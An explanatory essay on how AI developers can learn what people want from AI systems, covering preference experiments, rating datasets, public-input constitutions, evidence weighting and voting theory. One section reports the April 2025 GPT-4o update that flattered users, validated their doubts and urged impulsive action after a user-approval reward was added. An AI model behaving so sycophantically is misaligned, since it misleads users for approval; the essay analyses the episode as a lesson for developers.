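People can choose only among the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* argues that AI models' responses are often too alike for comparisons between them to reveal how people's values differ. For the paper's dataset, researchers therefore generated deliberately dissimilar responses and collected 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries.

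### Choices or written instructions?

A developer could instead let people describe what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 267 US adults. Each participant chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, with the prizes and odds stated. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, with real money at stake. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves.

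The researchers gave the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each person and counted how often it predicted that person's new choices.

| What Claude had to go on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
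| All 13 of the person's choices | 74% |

Two choices predicted as well as the written instructions did if they came from the harder questions. Nearly everyone would choose the same lottery in most of the easy questions, so those answers revealed little about the person. Using all 13 choices gave a reliable but small advantage of less than half a question out of 13.

The fourth row shows that words could carry almost as much information as choices, but the participants' instructions weren't very informative. They averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546.

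Predictions from choices had the greatest advantage over predictions from instructions for people who broke the standard theory of rational choice. Someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but then prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair divides both chances by four, so in theory the preference shouldn't flip. People may not know they have this habit, which would make it hard to put into instructions. Each such reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for predictions from instructions and 2.6 points for predictions from choices.

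Participants also chose which version of the AI should act for them, the one based on their choices or the one based on their written instructions. The choice-based version predicted better for 46% of participants and the instruction-based version for 28%, with the rest tied. Among participants for whom one version predicted better, 56% picked it, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. A settings page that lets users choose between "learn from what I do" and "follow what I write" therefore can't rely on them to pick the one that predicts them better.

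These were quick decisions about small sums, and the later lotteries closely resembled the earlier ones. People's wishes about a chatbot's honesty or warmth involve many more considerations. The experiment also judged both methods by what people went on to choose. If someone writes "don't let me take big risks" and then takes big risks, an AI that gambles on their behalf scores well, even though it may not serve them well. Ellis and Huang accept that a person's true preferences may be unclear when impulse or a wish to look good makes their choices differ from their words.

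Developers may already be settling such conflicts without announcing it. When the researchers supplied choices and instructions that pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. The researchers think this reflects differences in how the two companies train their models.

### What raters reward

Lotteries leave out most of what people care about in a chatbot. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, allows a better test. Its participants first scored how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them in an AI model. They then rated up to four real responses to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes data from 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses from 21 models.

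This table shows how ratings differed when a response had more of a given feature, by one standard deviation, and was otherwise similar.

| Feature of the response | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Phrases of caution | about 0 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.1 |

Length had the strongest link to ratings, but the survey hadn't asked about it. The median response had only 57 words, so "longer" often meant a second paragraph. People who wanted more than 57 words in 2023 may well think current chatbots write too much.

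Chen and colleagues then checked whether people who said they valued a quality gave higher ratings to responses that had it. People's stated priorities made almost no difference to their ratings when one measure of quality was used, a computed feature of the text such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. Priorities did matter under another measure, other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the response. For example, people who cared more about safety gave relatively higher ratings to models that others had found safe. This link disappeared when the researchers deliberately mismatched the qualities, such as by pairing a person's interest in safety with a model's reputation for creativity.

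The first result is weak evidence that people don't know what they want, because it measured safety by counting cautionary phrases, and that count was almost unrelated to how safe participants found a response. A chatbot that gives the right dose of a medicine is safer than one that gives the wrong dose with three warnings. The second result is better evidence, and it suggests that people do partly reward what they say they value. But the effect was only about one point on the 100-point scale, and models with a good reputation for one quality usually had a good reputation for the others too, which makes the qualities hard to separate.

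Specific requests were more informative about preferences for specific features than general priorities were. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later answers. Their general priorities, such as caring more about factuality than creativity, didn't predict how much weight they gave length. A developer deciding how long answers should be would learn more by asking users about length than about helpfulness.

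Knowing a person's priorities or past ratings barely helped predict which response they would prefer. The most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%, while a better model of what people like in general raised it by 1.11 points. Participants differed in lasting ways, but a median of six conversations each was too few to identify those differences. Two choices revealed much more about a person in the lottery experiment because lotteries differ in only a few respects.

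### One word, several meanings

PRISM also asked participants to describe in their own words how an AI model should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) studied all 1,500 answers, which came from English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common wish, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

Most of those who asked for truthfulness just used words like "factual" or "accurate". When people explained what they meant, they described several different things:

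- Some wanted all sides of a question, so that they could make up their own minds.
- Some wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts.
- A smaller group wanted claims that had been through a process such as peer review.
- Others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular, and objected to "censorship" or political correctness.

These definitions lead to the same answer about the boiling point of water but to different answers on contested subjects, where a developer most needs guidance. In one PRISM conversation, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the accurate answers as propaganda. Two raters could choose opposite answers to that question, each believing theirs was truthful. The reward model would then be trained on one vote for each answer, with no record that both raters had asked for the truth.

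People disagreed more about whether AI should seem human. About 15% of participants brought it up, of whom 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Safety restrictions came up in 11% of answers, with 65% of those in favor and 23% against. Many wishes were conditional, such as no abusive language "unless expressly requested". People can't express a condition like that by choosing between two responses unless the request happens to include it.

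The percentages are rough. Answers averaged 40 words, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Two people who sorted the same answers into categories agreed only moderately. The distinctions between kinds of truth don't depend on exact counts, though, because they come from reading what people wrote.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked the facts in 50 conversations. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained an error. In two cases, the user had preferred the response with the most mistakes. These cases show how someone can sincerely want the truth and still reward a falsehood, because people usually ask questions when they don't know the answer. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and models have improved since 2023.

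### The update that users liked

In April 2025, a similar problem affected ChatGPT on a much larger scale. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

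Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. It also did well on automated tests, though none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

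User approval misled the company both when it trained the model and when it tested the result. The trial with users relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that had helped train the model, so it was poorly suited to detecting a fault those clicks had encouraged.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Another reason may be that people rate one response at a time. A writer may enjoy hearing that her story is brilliant and click the thumbs-up. But she learns nothing from the praise if the chatbot says the same about every story, and she might well reject such a chatbot if someone described it to her. Her ratings could therefore be sincere and still help produce a chatbot she doesn't want.

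Clicks are still useful. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is a good reason to treat it as a fault report and to be more suspicious of a thumbs-up. The company also changed several things at once, so it could give only an early assessment of how much the new reward had contributed. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behavior problems, even if trial users approved.

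### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which no longer had the April update, from ChatGPT. Many users were upset. Some had built their work around the older model, and others missed its warmth or felt they had lost a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that withdrawing it so suddenly had been a mistake. The company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, amid further protests, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

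That figure understates how many people preferred GPT-4o. Only paying customers could select it, and they had to pick it over a newer default. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT each week, so even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. But the loudest protesters were self-selected, so their messages don't show what most users wanted.

One argument for discounting GPT-4o users' attachment to the model is that OpenAI partly produced it by training the model to please people, so their loyalty isn't independent proof that the model is good for them. Someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort may also find it hard to notice if it is making them lonelier. But people grow attached to teachers and neighborhoods through exposure too, and we don't usually dismiss those attachments for that reason. Many GPT-4o users also had practical reasons for their attachment, such as preferring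 its help with creative writing.

The protests were good evidence that suddenly removing GPT-4o would hurt some people, and that OpenAI should therefore give notice and time to adjust. They were much weaker evidence about how a chatbot should treat everyone else. To learn more, OpenAI could have asked users attached to GPT-4o what they valued in it, let them use its successor for a month, and then asked whether they still wanted the old model back. By then, users who had only disliked the change would probably have stopped wanting it back, leaving those who had lost something they valued.

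### What developers have done with public input

Developers have also asked the public directly what rules their models should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 US adults to help write a *constitution*, a list of principles for training an AI model. In Anthropic's method, an AI model compares responses using such principles, replacing many of the human comparisons used in RLHF. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

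Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit statements and vote on one another's, to contribute 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of this constitution's content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and was about as capable.

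When Anthropic trained its Claude 3 models in 2024, it added a principle from the project on respect for disability rights, but it didn't replace its own constitution with the public's. The method left out statements that divided participants, such as those about whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, so the public's constitution shows only what these Americans agreed on.

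In February 2025, OpenAI reported pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which informed some changes to the Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes another study of about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, with a third in the United States. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices.

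OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This probably overstates their agreement with the Model Spec itself, because the model had already learned from human preferences and may have relied on them where the rules were vague. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

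Two summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe what the company did about them:

| What participants favored | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Political content written for a broad audience | Adopted, as a clarification that the existing permission covers any topic, politician or party |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
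| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed, pending research and safeguards |

OpenAI adopted the change that fitted its existing policy and held back the two that would have loosened its restrictions. This alone doesn't show that it ignored the public, because participants had judged individual responses without considering wider risks, and tailored propaganda can harm people who never asked for it. A user who wants help persuading one neighbor isn't thinking about a campaign that sends a different message to each of a million voters. But OpenAI weighed that risk by itself, when it could have explained it to the participants and asked them again. It acknowledges that it never checked its final proposals with them.

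OpenAI soon reversed its decision on erotica. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon generate it for verified adults (Fortune, 2025). The public's answers may have contributed to the reversal, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since rivals such as xAI had already introduced sexually explicit chatbots.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a newer project, tries to record why people prefer a response. It uses further answers from the same participants, who rated criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning the data, OpenAI published about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. A developer can read and dispute these criteria, which isn't possible with only a score from a reward model.

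To test the criteria, the researchers used them to score new responses and asked 982 people, about 300 of them new to the project, to rank those responses. People preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores matched the group's average ranking about 75% of the time. We would expect this difference if people disagree with one another, since no single score can predict both sides of a disagreement.

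OpenAI published the criteria as a research tool and says they don't represent its own views. It also made a shorter version, which keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. On average, participants approved of a criterion that the response should stick to those advantages and of another that it should discuss gender equality, but the shorter version kept only the second.

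## How can conflicting evidence be combined?

Suppose a survey finds that 60% of adults support a new rule on AI, while a deliberative poll finds that 48% do (both figures are invented). Reporting the average, 54%, makes sense only if both polls measured the same thing.

Two studies share a target quantity if they would give the same number had both been carried out without flaws. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) used this test in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* to combine eight studies of a treatment for pregnant women. The studies differed in design, dose and population. The researchers wrote down the exact question they wanted to answer, then imagined a version of each study carried out perfectly.

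The two polls fail this test because, even if both were perfect, the survey would measure how many people support the rule today, while the deliberative poll would measure how many would support it after studying it. A government should want to know both numbers, not just their average of 54%, because the gap between them suggests that support could fall once opponents start campaigning.

The government can still combine the polls if it settles on one target, such as the share of adults who would support the rule after hearing both sides. The survey is then an imperfect measure of that share. Turner and colleagues use the term *external bias* for the difference between what a study set out to measure and the target, and *internal bias* for the effect of flaws in the study itself. The survey has a lot of external bias because its respondents haven't heard the arguments. The deliberative poll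 has less, but it has internal bias if its participants are unusual or gave in to pressure from their groups.

Some evidence is too remote from the target to include. ChatGPT's user numbers may be related to support for the rule, but nobody could sensibly say how many percentage points they should add to or subtract from the estimate.

### Weighting by bias as well as sample size

For signals that do share a target, an analyst can write each result as

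result = true value + bias + sampling error

and give it the weight

w = 1/(s² + b²)

Here s is the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) and b is the typical size of the bias in either direction. Suppose the survey has a standard error of 1.5 points and a plausible bias of 10 points. The deliberative poll has a standard error of 4 points and a plausible bias of 5 points.

survey: 1/(1.5² + 10²) ≈ 0.0098

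deliberative poll: 1/(4² + 5²) ≈ 0.0244

combined estimate: (0.0098 × 60 + 0.0244 × 48)/(0.0098 + 0.0244) ≈ 51.4%

The deliberative poll gets 71% of the weight, though these standard errors imply that it had about 160 participants and the survey had 1,070. Interviewing more people for the survey would hardly help. Even if the survey covered every adult in the country, the combined estimate would rise only to 51.5%.

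The margin of error on the combined estimate is about 11 points, so the government can't tell whether most people would support the rule. An analyst who ignored bias would get 58.5%, with a margin of under 3 points, and confidently announce a majority. The answer depends heavily on the assumed biases:

| Plausible bias of the survey | Plausible bias of the deliberative poll | Combined estimate | Margin of error |
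|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 58.5% | 3 points |
| 5 | 10 | 57.7% | 9 points |
| 5 | 5 | 55.2% | 8 points |
| 10 | 10 | 54.4% | 14 points |
| 10 | 5 | 51.4% | 11 points |

If the analyst knows the direction of a bias, she should correct for it before weighting the evidence. Suppose surveys overstate considered support for rules like this one by 8 points, give or take 6. Correcting for this lowers the survey estimate from 60% to 52% and the combined estimate to about 50%.

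The formula assumes that the biases are independent, which is often false for polls. US pollsters struggle to reach the same kinds of people, so averaging more of their surveys often can't remove the error, according to *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025). Suppose the government had five surveys at 60% instead of one. If the analyst treated their biases as independent, the combined estimate would rise to 56%. But if all five put the same question to equally uninformed respondents, they would share nearly all of their bias, and the estimate should stay at about 51.5%.

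### Who decides how large the biases are?

The polls themselves don't supply the figures of 10 and 5 points. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, show how much a poll depends on assumptions of this kind. In the summer of 2024, a New York Times/Siena College poll reached 1,532 voters after calling more than 113,000, a response rate of about 1.4%. Its published margin of error was 2.8 points. Someone who assumes nothing about how the other 98.6% would vote faces, by Dominitz and Manski's formula, a total margin of error of

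½ × √(0.0136²/1,532 + 0.9864²) ≈ 49 points

Nearly all of a poll's apparent accuracy depends on the assumption that people who didn't respond resemble those who did. That assumption doesn't come from the poll's data, even though no pollster thinks the people who didn't respond could all support the same candidate.

Turner and colleagues got their figures from experts, who filled in a checklist of possible flaws for each study and marked a plausible range for each bias. The adjustments moved the combined estimate by only about 10% but nearly tripled its variance. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a simpler scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best, which gave randomized trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. Fixed weights like these are easy to apply but don't correct for the direction of a bias.

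Experts on AI policy often have a stake in the answer. An AI company could argue that surveys are badly biased, and a campaign group could argue the same about deliberative polls that companies pay for. It would help to estimate the bias of each source before anyone sees the results, and to base the estimates on past errors where possible, such as the gap between a local poll on a data center and the vote that followed.

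Analysts should also publish how large a bias would change the conclusion. In the example, if the deliberative poll's bias stays at 5 points, the combined estimate drops below half only when the survey's plausible bias exceeds 14 points. Opponents of the rule would then have to argue that the survey's bias is that large, which is more useful than arguing about whether polls are just talk.

### Combining purchases with survey answers

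Purchases can't show how people would respond to a product that nobody sells yet, and survey answers about it may be unreliable. Transport researchers developed a way to use both. In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada studied a route with 26 trains a day, four of which had high-grade cars at no extra fare. Those four were always full, so ticket sales couldn't show how many more passengers would come if the operator ran 13 of them. The researchers recorded whether travelers had gone by train, bus or car, and asked bus and car passengers what they would choose if there were more high-grade trains.

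Their model describes how attractive each option is to a traveler, U, in both kinds of data:

actual choices: U = βx + αw + noise

survey choices: U = βx + γz + noise

The features in x, such as travel time and cost, matter in both kinds of data. The β coefficients represent the traveler's tastes, which the model assumes are the same in both. The terms αw and γz cover whatever applies to only one kind of data, including survey biases and the appeal of trains that don't run yet.

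A *scale parameter*, μ, allows for differences in the amount of noise. Suppose a train is one unit more attractive than a bus. With μ at 1, 73% of people would choose the train. If survey answers were twice as noisy, μ would be 0.5 and only 62% would choose it. Without the scale parameter, an analyst would mistake careless answers for a weaker preference.

Morikawa and colleagues based their forecast on the model of actual choices and took only the appeal of high-grade trains from the survey. They predicted that running 13 of these trains would raise rail's share of trips from 73.5% to 77.4%, a gain of about 290,000 trips a year.

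The assumption of shared tastes looks doubtful in this case. Business travelers valued an hour of travel time at about 1,500 yen in their actual choices, 400 yen in the survey and 560 yen in the joint model. Analysts can check the assumption with the Swait-Louviere test, which compares the fit of one joint model with that of two separate ones. SurveyEngine's *RP/SP joint estimation in Apollo* advises against combining data that fail it. The measures of fit that Morikawa and colleagues report give a test statistic of

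2 × (427.59 − 149.25 − 271.18) ≈ 14.3

If tastes were shared, this number would exceed 7.8 only about one time in twenty. The calculation is rough because it treats several answers from the same traveler as independent.

An AI company could use this method to forecast demand for a chatbot that never stores conversations. Subscription records would show how customers respond to price, and a survey would show how much more they would pay for the extra privacy. The forecast would be more believable than one based on the survey alone.

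But people may judge the same quality differently in the abstract than when they use a product. In the data that Chen and colleagues analyzed, participants rated the importance of AI responses reflecting their values at 54 out of 100 beforehand, but at 67 when they explained why they had chosen a particular response. Researchers building a joint model would have to determine whether participants' tastes differed or they understood the questions differently.

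Like any method that relies on purchases, this one can't show whether the public wants AI development to slow down. It would also mislead if people judged policies and purchases by different standards. For example, some parents might buy a chatbot only to keep up with other families, but would vote to ban it.

### Which choices should count?

A developer can also get conflicting evidence from one person's choices. For example, the writer who rewards a chatbot for praising her stories might select "be honest" when a settings page asks how it should treat her work.

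The economists Bernheim and Rangel, who proposed excluding choices that people make without understanding the options, describe a choice by its options and its *ancillary conditions*. These are circumstances, such as which option is the default, that may affect what people choose but shouldn't affect what is good for them. Under Bernheim and Rangel's strict rule, one option is better for someone than another if she never chooses the second when both are available. The writer sometimes chooses flattery and sometimes honesty, so the rule doesn't rank them.

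Excluding misinformed choices can resolve some conflicts. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, when traffic comes from the right. We don't infer that they wanted to be hit by a car. Suppose the writer thought the chatbot's praise was a judgment of her story, when it praises every story the same way. If a short quiz confirmed the misunderstanding, the developer could set her ratings aside and follow her choice on the settings page.

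Some conflicts remain even when people understand what they are choosing. The writer may know that the praise is empty and enjoy it anyway. Some people would say that she judges her interests better in advance, and others that she can appreciate praise properly only when she receives it. Bernheim and Rangel concede that choices alone can't settle this disagreement. Asking her which choice should count doesn't settle it either, because she would be answering when she isn't receiving the praise, as she did on the settings page.

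Critics object that analysts rely on their own values when they decide which conditions make a choice suspect. For example, someone might talk to a chatbot late at night because he is lonely. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as a real need that changes what is good for a person, but would disregard a choice that someone made because he couldn't read the options in a dark room. Loneliness could reasonably be classed with either. The late-night conversations are evidence of what he needs if loneliness is like hunger, but only of impaired judgment if it is like the dark room. A company that earns money from long conversations has a financial reason to prefer the comparison with hunger.

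Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, find no consensus on such cases and argue that theorists should state which values they rely on. The economist Robert Sugden objects more broadly that most attempts to correct people's choices depend on the dubious idea that each person contains a rational agent whose hidden preferences economists can uncover. Thoma (2021) calls this objection powerful.

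The critics are right that discounting some choices involves a value judgment, but so does treating every click as equally good evidence. Bernheim and Rangel's best reply is that analysts can label a kind of choice as provisionally suspect and report the conclusion with and without those choices. If the evidence favors honesty in both cases, analysts don't need to settle the argument about loneliness.

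### From individual preferences to a group decision

Even if a developer knew exactly what every person wanted, it would still have to combine their wishes into one policy. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
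- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three options. Suppose they are ranking what a chatbot should do when asked for its political opinion: decline (A), present both sides (B), or answer frankly (C).

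| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three respectable voting rules pick three different winners:

- The *Borda count* gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- *Instant runoff* eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then A beats B by 12 to 11.
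- *Ranked pairs* compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, which is a circle. The rule drops the narrowest result, so B wins.

"What the majority wants" therefore has no single meaning here. Group decisions are still possible under Arrow's theorem, but whoever designs the method has to give up one of the conditions. Most voting rules violate the third condition, so opinions of other options can affect how the group ranks A and B.

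Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should deliberately choose how to handle conflicting feedback, using *social choice theory*, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. In one of their proposals, several people rank the responses to each prompt, a published voting rule combines their rankings, and developers train the reward model on the result. They expect this to be fairer and more widely accepted.

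Developers already use a voting rule, even if they didn't choose one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a standard reward model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count if it has unlimited data and can give each response any score. This favors responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, which can make a chatbot bland.

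Near-copies can also easily change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose 60 people prefer response P to response Q and 40 prefer Q, so P wins. Then suppose we add Q2, a paraphrase of Q that everyone likes slightly less. The 60 rank them P, Q, Q2 and the 40 rank them Q, Q2, P, so Q now beats P by 140 points to 120, though nobody has changed their mind. This is a practical problem because AI models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors, but it requires someone to define "close".

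A chatbot can also give different answers on different occasions, whereas a government can't enforce a law only on some days. Halpern and colleagues describe *maximal lotteries*, which are mixes of responses that no other mix would beat on average. For the 23 people, the chatbot would present both sides 64% of the time, decline 27% of the time and answer frankly 9% of the time. Users might reasonably find this arbitrary.

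People may also misreport what they want. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the developer uses the average, the first person can lower it from 5 to 4 by giving a 0. The median would be 6 whether or not that person answers honestly.

### Measuring how much people care

Rankings leave out the strength of people's preferences. If 60 residents would gain slightly from a data center and 40 would lose a great deal, a majority vote would approve it even if the total losses are far larger than the gains.

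Halpern and colleagues explain that a single comparison per person can't reveal how strongly people feel. If half the raters choose each of two responses, they may all be indifferent, or each half may strongly prefer its choice. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell these cases apart. The simplest method is to ask the same question twice. Indifferent people would give matching answers only about half the time, while people with strong preferences would nearly always repeat their answer. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

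Even a developer that knows how strongly people feel must still decide how to combine their preferences. Suppose one response is worth 2 points to each of two people, and another is worth 3 to one and 1 to the other. Adding the scores gives both responses 4, but multiplying them favors the first, 4 to 3, because the same total gives a smaller product when it is split unequally.

Voting systems can register how strongly people feel about an issue by making them give up influence on other issues. In *quadratic voting*, which Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl helped to develop, each voter gets a budget of credits to spend across several issues, and casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and five take 25. Because each extra vote requires more credits than the last, people have a reason to cast votes in proportion to how much they care about each issue, instead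 of spending everything on one. If the 60 residents each spent 1 credit in favor of the data center and the 40 each spent 25 against it, the opponents would win by 200 votes to 60. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting in 2019 to decide which spending bills to prioritize. Alessandra Casella's *storable votes* are simpler, and let people save a vote from one decision to use on another that matters more to them.

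Nine in ten Americans call AI guardrails important, but hardly anyone names AI as the top priority for Congress. Neither figure measures how much people would give up for guardrails. Pollsters could get a better estimate by asking people to divide 100 credits among AI rules, health care and the cost of living.

Quadratic voting is vulnerable to groups that coordinate. Ten votes cost one person 100 credits, but ten people can cast them for 1 credit each, so a campaign with many members, or one person with many fake accounts, can get the same influence for fewer credits. Because everyone has the same budget, the votes also show only how much someone cares about one issue compared with the others on the ballot. Someone who cares desperately about every issue would spend their credits in the same way as someone mildly interested in them all.

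## Which signal should count for which decision?

A signal can be excellent evidence of what people want without obliging anyone to follow it. For example, a good poll on the eve of an election may predict the result to within a point, but the winner takes office because of the vote.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws a similar distinction for the people whose ratings train chatbots. Their ratings may be *evidence*, which gives a developer reason to believe something, such as that a response is offensive. Or the raters may have *authority*, so that the developer has reason to act on their judgment even if the developer disagrees. In a third arrangement, *extension*, raters apply the developer's standards to more cases than its staff have time for, and the developer can overrule them freely.

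Among signals such as polls, purchases and votes, the most *informative* one for a decision is often not the most *legitimate*. The most informative signal is the best evidence of what people want from the decision, and the most legitimate is the one with the strongest claim to be followed.

### Consumer sovereignty

*Consumer sovereignty* is the view that people's choices as buyers and users should decide what gets made. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm a16z funds AI companies, makes a similar argument about AI in The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026). He says that voters in polls are "in a total panic" about AI, but "if you watch the revealed preferences, they're all using AI". In his account, people exaggerate when asked for their opinion but act more calmly and rationally, for example by asking ChatGPT about a skin condition or what a partner meant by a text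 message.

Milton Friedman gave the best general argument for this view in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). In a market, each person can "vote" for the color of tie they want and get it, and nobody has to wear the majority's choice. Similarly, someone who dislikes chatbots can avoid them without taking one away from a neighbor who needs help with a tax form.

Friedman's argument works when a choice mainly affects the person who makes it, as when someone buys a tie, but many of the effects of AI that worry people fall on others. Markets also give more say to people with more money.

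A defender of consumer sovereignty could answer that governments should tax AI companies for harm such as noise or pollution, and then let people buy what they like. That is a good answer where someone can measure the harm. But somebody still has to decide how high the tax should be, and people's purchases can't show them, so consumer sovereignty can't replace politics.

Andreessen's claim is also partly a forecast that what people do will eventually prevail over what they say. It may well be right that nearly everyone will use AI, though not everyone does yet. But governments can still regulate something nearly everyone uses, as they do by requiring seat belts in cars. Voting is also something people do, and in November 2026 American voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures.

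### Majority rule

Someone who has never used a chatbot has one vote, the same as the head of an AI company. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method of choosing between two options that always gives a result (which may be a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single voter who changes sides break a tie.

The Marquis de Condorcet gave a different argument in 1785. If 1,001 people judge independently, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time when each person has a 55% chance of being right, but almost always wrong when each has a 45% chance. Respondents averaged 48% on Rutgers' factual statements about AI, so Condorcet's argument gives little reason to settle technical questions by poll. May's argument doesn't depend on voters knowing more than anyone else.

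The main danger is that a majority can burden a minority while losing little itself. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that an AI system that reflects majority values can impose such burdens. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of raters who mostly fail to notice antisemitic tropes. A model trained on the majority's ratings would learn to treat such tropes as harmless.

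Most democracies protect rights that a majority can't vote away, because a group might lose every vote. Defenders of majority rule reply that people who lose one vote can win the next, which is a fair point only when majorities change from issue to issue.

A survey doesn't have the authority of a vote, even when it measures opinion more accurately. The pollster writes the question, opponents have no chance to campaign against the proposal, and people outside the sample have no say. Legislators may be making a mistake if they reject a rule that 60% of respondents support, but they aren't overriding the result of a vote.

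### Considered opinion

Fishkin thinks governments should listen to what a majority would want after thinking about the issue. We wouldn't convict someone on a vote the jury took before the trial. In 2011, Japan was considering a pension system in which workers would invest for their own retirement. In a deliberative poll, support fell from 69% to 29% once participants had considered the risk they would bear.

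The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to letting such a group decide for everyone else. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she says these groups are appealing because they both filter out ill-informed opinions and mirror the population. She argues that supporters can't rely on both. If the group should decide because its judgment is better, a panel of experts might be better still. Its resemblance to the public is also a weak reason to let it decide, because deliberation has made its opinions different from the public's.

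People who didn't take part also can't assume that they would have joined the group's majority, because the minority heard the same arguments. Lafont points out that someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. A representative sample includes people who agree with Oxfam and people who agree with the Chamber.

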